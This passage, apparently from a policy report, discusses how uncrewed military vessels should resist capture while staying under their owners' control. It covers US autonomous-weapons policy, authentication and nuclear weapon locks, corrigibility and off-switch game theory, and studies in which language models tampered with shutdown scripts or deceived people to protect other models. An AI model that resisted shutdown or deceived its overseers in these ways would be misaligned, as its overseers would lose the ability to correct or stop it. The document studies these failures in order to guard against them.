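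The directive applies to lethal and non-lethal force, so it would cover a dazzling light that chose its own targets. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to mines. It therefore excludes an erasure device on platform A and any boarder-triggered device that counts as a mine. The second exclusion is odd, because such a device leaves less room for human judgement than almost any other weapon. Other rules limit mines, but the officials who review autonomous weapons under this directive would have no reason to examine one.

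The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The campaign group Human Rights Watch objects that the directive explains neither what level is appropriate nor who decides. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator.

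The clause on protection against interference requires hardware and software to have "appropriate" safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in keeping with what could happen if the weapon attacked the wrong target or unauthorised people interfered with it. The anti-tamper policy described earlier protects technology from study. This clause also covers people making a weapon do something its owner never intended, so it is more relevant to the gun on platform B and the missiles on C. It does not call for force against the people interfering.

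The 2012 version explicitly mentioned failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Human Rights Watch criticises the removal of that phrase. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had dropped the word "control" for technical accuracy. The change probably matters less than it seems, because the new text still requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties, but the old wording described a seizure more plainly.

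The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch the system's functions on and off. It also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

#### The exemption for defending uncrewed platforms

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. One of the directive's exemptions from this review covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

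This exemption is broader in one respect than the one for crewed ships, which covers only weapons meant to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. The clause on uncrewed platforms has no such condition, so it could cover a weapon that slowly destroys equipment near the platform even when an operator would have had ample time to decide.

Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, also found the wording loose. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, he says that much depends on the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagines a robot that may fight enemy tanks so long as it does not target humans, and the reporter adds that tanks usually have people inside. Boarders' boats do too, and the directive does not make clear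 whether an occupied boat is still only a materiel target. If it is, the exemption covers an attack that will probably kill the boarders; otherwise, the exemption does not apply.

| Weapon or defence | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Erasure device on an unarmed submersible | Outside it |
| Mine | Outside it |
| Gun that fires only at people an operator has selected | Covered, but exempt from senior review |
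| Supervised gun that selects incoming missiles or empty drones | Covered, but exempt from senior review |
| Supervised gun that selects boats with people in them | Covered; unclear whether it is exempt |
| Gun that selects people on the deck | Covered, and needs senior review |

The exemption removes only the senior review. Lawyers must still examine the weapon, and engineers must still test it under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt.

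A weapon that selects people falls outside the exemption, but the directive does not forbid it. Human Rights Watch notes that officials may approve such a weapon and that the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The strictness of the review in practice is hard to judge because no weapon had yet been required to go through it by 2019, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense, and officials have since declined to discuss individual weapons.

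#### Whether the directive is still in force

In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to revise the directive and told him to review it every year (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The deadline passed in early September, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest available, but anyone relying on it should check for a newer version.

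Other documents suggest that the Pentagon expects to give software more freedom. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. In a chapter on the future, it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's copy of a Bloomberg report. The passage does not authorise any weapon, and the doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

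### When the radio link fails

All of this supervision depends on the link between the operator and the platform. Sparrow and colleagues call that link a weak point and an obvious target for a capable enemy. A submersible always has difficulty maintaining the link, and any signal it sends may reveal its presence.

The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must prepare for. It does not specify what a platform should do when it loses contact with its operator, so the owner has to decide that in advance.

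| What the platform does | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continues its task | Jamming achieves little | Its orders may be out of date |
| Waits where it is | The owner knows where to look | So may the captor |
| Returns to a safe place | The owner may recover it intact | It needs reliable navigation, and others may predict its route |
| Shuts down and drifts | It will not attack anyone | It is easy to take and may be a hazard to ships |
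| Erases its keys | The secrets are safe | It may be unable to reconnect |
| Destroys itself | The captor gets little | It may kill bystanders |
| Fires on anyone who boards | It may stop a captor | Nobody can call it off |

A lost link is weak evidence of a seizure, because storms, faults and coastal hills also interrupt radio signals. If platform B lost contact 50 times a year and a seizure was the cause once, a rule that treated every loss as a seizure would be wrong 98 per cent of the time. The rule would be unworkable for platform A, which loses contact whenever it dives. The platform should therefore look for a second sign, such as being towed off course.

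Because such a rule replaces an operator's judgement, an officer should approve each one by name and set an end date for it. Sparrow and colleagues note that a system that cannot communicate with a controller may keep fighting after the war ends.

#### Whether a supervised weapon may fire without supervision

Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement, which they cannot do once the link is down. The exemption is better read as no longer applying when nobody can intervene. An owner could argue that the weapon still qualifies because it was *designed* for supervision, but that would make the condition almost worthless when it matters most.

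Breaking Defense seems to take the looser view, as its reporter writes that a weapon may still fire if the network goes down and no supervisor is on site. But he is discussing a different clause, which lets networked weapons defend installations with people in them even if the weapons are elsewhere. That clause also covers only operator-supervised weapons, so it raises the same difficulty. The article gives a reason for caution: Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003.

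There is a serious argument for letting platform C defend itself against missiles while its link is down. An incoming missile has nobody aboard and may arrive within a minute, and an enemy who can disarm the vessel by jamming its link will do so. If the owner accepts this argument, it should limit the weapon to targets that move in ways no crewed boat or aircraft could, and seek senior approval instead of relying on the exemption.

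The argument does not extend to boarders. They arrive slowly, they may be survivors, and the harm they can do depends mostly on what the owner has left unlocked. When the link fails, B's gun and C's missiles should lock until an authorised controller releases them. This does reward jamming, because a captor who cuts the link can then climb aboard without being shot at. But he gets a platform with no working keys and weapons he cannot readily fire, and the owner can bear that loss more easily than the killing of a lifeboat crew.

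Otherwise, A can carry on and surface at the agreed time. B should head for a safe harbour if it can navigate, and C should head for its escort.

### What other governments may agree to

The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the Red Cross objects partly because an operator who activates such a weapon may not know exactly whom it will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to protect civilians as the laws of war require. The UN human rights office has added that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them.

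Governments discussed this in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose second protocol restricts booby-traps. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. An expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible text. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked it to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

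About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said states would decide this at the end and might combine binding and non-binding parts.

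Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). That majority has little effect in a body where one state's refusal can block agreement.

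Until at least late 2028, then, this process is unlikely to produce a new treaty banning guns that select boarders as targets by themselves. The existing laws of war still apply to such guns, including the duties to spare civilians and take precautions.

The Red Cross proposal would forbid that gun on all three platforms. It would let an operator fire B's gun and would probably allow C to shoot down missiles under restrictions. The negotiators would still have to decide whether software that aims at an occupied boat is targeting the boat or the people in it. Their answer would settle most cases on platform B, because there is little to hit in a small open boat except the people.

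## Whether an autonomous system should resist being taken over by people

A platform can resist a captor by refusing commands, without using a gun or an explosive charge. For example, a boat might ignore a forged radio order to sail to a foreign port. This hurts nobody, and the boat still obeys its authorised controller.

The platform may also *disable itself* by locking its weapons, stopping its engine or erasing its cryptographic keys. The captor still has the hull but cannot use what the platform has locked or erased, and the owner may not be able to either, at least for a while.

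Finally, the system may *act against the person*, even without a weapon. A boat can drown people by turning sharply to throw them off its deck, or by heading out to sea with them aboard.

A platform only has to recognise that the sender is not its controller to refuse a command, but acting against someone also requires judging what that person intends, which software does badly.

### How a platform recognises its controller

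Authentication means checking that a command comes from somebody entitled to give it. The controller's equipment holds a secret key and uses it to attach a code to each order. The platform checks the code and checks that the order is new, so an enemy can't record a genuine order and resend it later. Without the key, forging a valid code is practically impossible.

Authenticating an order proves only that the sender has the key. A captor may have bought the key from a traitor, as the Soviet Union bought American keys from John Walker, or may be threatening the person who holds it. Authentication also protects only the orders, so a captor who spoofs the navigation signals can bring the platform to the wrong harbour while it follows its owner's order to go home.

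Authentication can fail by accepting a captor or by rejecting the rightful controller. The second error is easy to overlook because it involves no enemy. It may occur because the operator has an outdated key, salt water has damaged the antenna, or a recovery crew has left the right device ashore. Designers can reduce one error by tolerating more of the other. For example, a second password would stop some captors, but it would also lock out some legitimate technicians who are tired or working in poor conditions.

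Suppose that people try to command or open a fleet's platforms 1,000 times, and that captors make ten of these attempts. The check accepts 98 per cent of rightful controllers and 5 per cent of captors. (These figures are invented.)

| | Attempts | Pass the check | Fail the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightful controllers | 990 | 970.2 | 19.8 |
| Captors | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Somebody who passes the check is almost certainly authorised, but 68 per cent of the people who fail (19.8 of 29.3) are authorised too. If captors made 100 of the 1,000 attempts, as they might in a war, that figure would be 16 per cent. Refusing a command after a failed check is therefore reasonable, but the failure is a poor reason to hurt anyone.

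### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States had to solve a similar problem for its nuclear weapons. Around 1960, allied pilots in Europe sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. In a well-known story, an American official asked a young sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and the official told him to shoot the bomb instead. American scientists developed the permissive action link around this time. It is a lock built into a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

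The locks follow the same principle. On later models, entering too many wrong codes makes the weapon unusable until it goes back to the factory, but does nothing to the person who entered them.

The Department of Energy's current policy, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), defines use control as measures that "ensure timely authorized use" while preventing or delaying an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Under this definition, control fails if an authorised user cannot use the weapon when needed, as well as if an unauthorised person can detonate it.

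The order also requires protection against "denial of authorized use", which means an unauthorised act that stops a weapon from working as intended or makes people believe it is broken. The lock-out error is similar, but it can happen without an unauthorised act, as when a faulty sensor locks out a rightful controller. The order gives no figures for how often either error occurs.

Uncrewed platforms are vulnerable to denial of service. If a boat locked permanently after five wrong codes, an enemy could disable it from a distance by transmitting five. A delay that grew with each failure would be safer, at least for orders that arrive by radio.

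The nuclear precedent supports locking platform C's missiles, but only up to a point. Nuclear weapons normally have guards nearby, so a lock may only need to gain them time. A captor who cannot fire a missile can still take it apart. The order also calls for measures to help recapture and recover stolen weapons, which implies that a lock alone is not enough.

A coded lock also depends on someone being able to send the code. For decades the missiles on American submarines had no permissive action links, partly because communication with a submerged submarine is unreliable. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required many crew members to cooperate. Platform C has the same communication problem, and it has no crew to carry out such procedures.

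A lock also gives no protection once somebody has opened it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on military strategy, argues that American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises a nuclear strike, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. It concludes that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires. The owner of platform C would face a milder form of this problem if it unlocked the missiles before every dangerous voyage, because they would then be unlocked when capture was most likely.

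### Corrigibility

A permissive action link does not plan, but more capable software might compare several ways of completing its task, some of which could involve preventing people from switching it off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by authorised controllers.

The term comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They require it to

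- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

These conditions concern only the programmers. A platform could meet all of them and still refuse to obey a captor, so it could be both corrigible and hard to steal.

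It is hard to get software that pursues a goal to leave its off switch alone, because for almost any goal it will achieve more if it keeps running. An obvious remedy is to give it a score for being shut down, but the score has to be exactly right.

Suppose a boat's software scores 100 for finishing a patrol, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator will shut it down first. The software can block the operator's signal, which cuts the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent, or behave alarmingly enough to raise it to 90 per cent. Either action takes time away from the patrol and reduces the score for finishing to 95. The table gives the average score for each choice.

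| Score for being shut down | Do neither | Block the signal | Alarm the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The software does best by blocking the shutdown signal if its score for shutting down is too low, and by frightening the operator into shutting it down if that score is too high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. The software has no reason to interfere only when shutting down and continuing to operate score the same.

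This balance is fragile. It also creates a problem for a platform at risk of capture, because software that gains nothing from avoiding shutdown has no more incentive to resist shutdown by a captor than by its owner. Nor does it have any incentive to repair a broken shutdown switch. Soares and colleagues regarded the problem of corrigibility as unsolved, and researchers are still working on it. Nayebi (2026) restates their conditions and describes corrigibility as a safety target that does not require anyone to specify all of human value.

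### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a positive reason for a machine to keep its off switch. They imagine a robot that is designed to benefit a human but is uncertain how to do so. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

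Suppose the robot's software assigns a 60 per cent probability to U being +10 and a 40 per cent probability to U being −10. The human knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot does best by waiting, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. If the robot is certain that U is +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does better by bypassing the human if she might press the switch by mistake.

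The result depends on the human's choice being a good guide to U. This fails with a captor, who wants to stop the actions that help the owner and permit the ones that hurt it. If he controls the switch, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 10 = −4, and the robot should act without him.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

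Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. E[π′] measures how much, on average, the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. It is positive for a sensible owner, so greater uncertainty makes waiting more worthwhile, but negative for a captor, so Δ is also negative and greater uncertainty makes waiting worse.

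"The Off-Switch Game" gives a harmless example of the wrong person at the switch, in which a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The paper leaves the addition of a second human to future work, but a platform at sea may have to deal with an owner and a captor at once. If p is the chance that the person at the switch is the owner, waiting in the example above is worth 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4. Acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better only if p is more than 0.6.

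Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to keep its off switch.

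Soares and colleagues had already raised an objection to relying on uncertainty. A machine can be uncertain about what people want and still be wrong about how to find out. They imagine one that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction, learns that drugs produce it, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. A platform could make a similar mistake about whom to serve. If its designers wrongly defined the rightful controller, it might treat their attempt to correct the definition as a takeover.

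### A rule for when to resist

The choice between yielding and resisting depends on how likely the person is to be authorised and on how bad each mistake would be. Let

- p be the chance that the person is authorised,
- C be the cost of yielding to a captor,
- B be the cost of resisting a rightful controller.

Yielding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and resisting has an expected cost of p × B. Resisting is better when p × B < (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

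p < C/(B + C)

If yielding to a captor is ten times as bad as resisting a rightful controller, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91, and the platform should resist unless it is at least 91 per cent sure that the person is a rightful controller. If resisting a rightful controller is ten times as bad as yielding to a captor, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.09, and the platform should yield unless the person is very probably a captor. The same rule gives the threshold of 0.6 in the off-switch example, where C = 6 and B = 4.

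Suppose somebody has failed the authentication check on platform B, the patrol boat. If letting a captor use the boat would do $1 million of harm, and locking out a rightful controller would waste a day and cost $100,000, the boat should lock when the probability that the person is authorised is below 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. In peacetime, 68 per cent of those who fail the check are authorised, which is below the threshold, so the boat should lock.

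Suppose the autonomous boat resists by shooting at a boat carrying three people, each with a one in three chance of dying. If the owner values a life at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use, one expected death raises B to $10.1 million. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 10.1), or 0.09, so the autonomous boat should not shoot at p = 0.68, or even at the wartime figure of 0.16. Locking does not kill anyone and can be reversed in harbour, so the possible deaths do not affect the decision to lock.

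This calculation favours force because it counts the deaths of rightful controllers but not those of captors. If captors' deaths count equally, as they should in most peacetime cases, shooting causes $10 million of loss in deaths even when it stops a real captor from doing $1 million of harm, so no value of p can justify it.

The rule also assumes that resistance always works. If the lock stopped only half of captors, it would prevent only half of C, and the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.83. No one can know p precisely, either. The rule is more useful to designers comparing responses as they set the platform's limits than to software deciding how to respond to a stranger on deck.

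#### Stopping should be easier than starting

A lock that prevents strangers from controlling an uncrewed boat can cause deaths if it blocks the wrong command. For example, if the boat is heading for a crowded ferry and rejects an order to stop because its controller cannot prove who he is, people may die. The owner should therefore require different proof for different commands.

| Command | If the platform obeys a captor | If it refuses the rightful controller | Proof to ask for |
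|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | It is easier to take | It may hit somebody | Very little |
| Change course | The captor may sail it away | It may miss its task | A valid key |
| Open the stored data | The captor learns secrets | A technician waits | A valid key and approval from ashore |
| Release weapons | People may die | Friendly forces may lose protection | Keys from two people |

Near a harbour, it makes sense to let almost anybody stop platform B but only its authorised controller restart it. This makes the boat easier to capture, but a captor with a jammer and a tow rope could probably take it anyway. The same policy would make no sense for platform C in a war, because an enemy could halt the vessel before attacking it. C should require a valid key even for an order to stop, which is another reason to keep an escort nearby.

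### Whether resistance would spread to the owner

Security engineers start from the danger that an enemy will take over a weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons reflects this concern by requiring the Department of Defense to monitor changes to a weapon or its surroundings that might call for new tests of whether it can still "resist interference by unauthorized parties". A weapon can resist such interference and still let operators deactivate it, as the directive also requires, as long as it can tell operators from intruders.

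Some AI researchers worry about what happens when it can't. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Software that has learned to prevent captors from shutting it down may learn to prevent shutdown in general.
2. Authorised controllers sometimes look like captors, for example when their key fails or they climb aboard in an emergency.
3. So the software may resist its authorised controllers too.

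The second premise is true, but whether the first is true depends on how designers build the resistance. A lock that compares two codes does not learn, so it cannot extend its resistance to new situations. Soares and colleagues accept that it is easy to make simple machines shut down when someone presses a button. The problem arises when software can evaluate options such as disabling the button or deceiving the person who might press it.

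They also doubt that designers can safely add restraints later. Nobody should fix a toaster that burns bread, they write, by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". On this view, training a platform to fight off captors and then forbidding it to fight its owner would be bad design, even if the prohibition seemed to work.

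#### Experiments with language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether large language models, the software behind chatbots, interfere with their own shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of questions to answer on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, for example by altering the script.

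Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 96 to 98 per cent), even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. The rate varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instruction. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. If a model on a military platform behaved the same way, the owner's standing orders would be a poor place to put a rule about shutdown.

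Interpretations of the behaviour differ. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that resistance vanished when the prompt clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and that the same wording stopped it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Models also complied perfectly when told to shut down after finishing the task. The article suggests that the resistance came from conflicting instructions rather than a survival drive, though it does not rule out self-preservation. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, which describes a one-week attempt to repeat the experiment, attributes this analysis to researchers at Google DeepMind.

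The two sets of results can both be right, because the researchers did not all test the same models, and telling a model not to interfere with a shutdown is different from telling it that shutdown matters more than its task. The milder explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, is only partly reassuring for an operator. Orders at sea often conflict, and a boat that carries on when it should shut down is just as dangerous if ambiguous instructions are the cause.

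Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a language model controlling a camera-equipped robot dog on patrol in a room. A large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" would turn the robot off. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it. The test resembles a military patrol more closely than a quiz does, but a robot dog in a room is still very different from a missile-carrying vessel.

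*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback) describes another study, from April 2026, in which researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested seven models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI system. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain told the Gemini 3 Pro model to decommission a server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models used deception to try to prevent such shutdowns. If models did this in a fleet, an owner could not rely on one boat to disable another that an enemy had captured. But a model may behave differently in routine work than in a fictional scenario.

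*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) warns against drawing large conclusions from these experiments. It accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that this is a much weaker claim than the claim that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic. It argues that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results for twelve of the models could count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. It also questions whether resisting shutdown is always undesirable. An obvious exception may be a platform that ignores a captor.

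These experiments are very weak evidence about military platforms now in service. Nothing in the coverage of the Dive-LD and Saildrone captures suggests that a language model controlled either craft, and a conventional autopilot does not search for ways to keep running. The experiments tested whether models would obey a legitimate instruction to stop. None compared how models respond to a rightful controller and to a captor, or tested whether training a model to resist captors makes it more likely to resist its owner.

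A developer could test whether training a model to refuse unauthorised takeovers also makes it more likely to resist authorised shutdowns, by comparing a copy trained this way with one that was not. The test should include cases where the authorised controller's key fails. Until someone has run this test on a particular system, its owner should keep learned software out of the decision to resist a takeover. A small, separate component can check the keys and operate the locks, and the planning software should have no means of changing it. The owner should also avoid rewarding the planning software for staying in operation, because that would give it a reason to get around the locks.

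### When people disagree about who is in charge

The discussion so far has assumed that the rightful controller is a known person whom the platform may fail to recognise. During a mutiny or a coup, the platform may recognise everyone correctly and still be unable to determine whose orders to follow.

In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers in a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle, while a nuclear device was ready for a test in the Algerian desert. France exploded the device within days, and some accounts hold that the government wanted to keep it from the rebels. A coded lock would not have kept the device from them if the officers who knew the code had joined the revolt, because knowing the code would not have proved that those officers should still be authorised to use it.

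Soares and colleagues define corrigibility in terms of a system's creators, which doesn't settle who should control a military platform. A navy that buys a platform from a foreign company would not want the manufacturer to keep the power to switch it off. The owner has to name the platform's authorised controllers and decide who can replace them.

Owners can make it harder for one disloyal person to take control by requiring two keys, as American missile crews do. But this also makes it more likely that the owners will be locked out. Suppose each key holder is available 95 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the two holders are independent, requiring both keys instead of one cuts the chance that every key is in disloyal hands from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but raises the chance that a needed key holder is unavailable from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

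| Keys required | Chance that the owner can give an order | Chance that disloyal holders can |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 95% | 1% |
| Two of two | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three keys works well on both counts and suits an order to release C's missiles. The last column assumes that the holders' loyalties are independent. They are not independent in a coup, because the conspirators recruit one another, so the three holders should come from different commands.

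*Unlawful orders* raise a different problem, because nobody doubts the controller's identity. A sailor must refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as one to shoot survivors in the water. A platform built to do the same would have to judge its controllers' orders for itself. It would then no longer be reliably under their control, and its judgement might be worse than theirs.

A reasonable compromise is to let the platform refuse orders to attack but never an authorised order to stop. Its designers can build in limits on what it will fire at, and lawyers can review those limits before it sails. Wrongly refusing to stop is the more serious failure because there may be no other way to prevent the harm, whereas a commander can usually find another way to act if the platform wrongly refuses to fire.

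The same distinction helps when two people with valid keys give conflicting orders. The platform should lock its weapons, go to a place the owner chose in advance, and wait until the people have settled the dispute. It should not try to work out which of them represents the lawful government. This leaves the decision to people, but it is not neutral, because one side may have needed the weapons more than the other.
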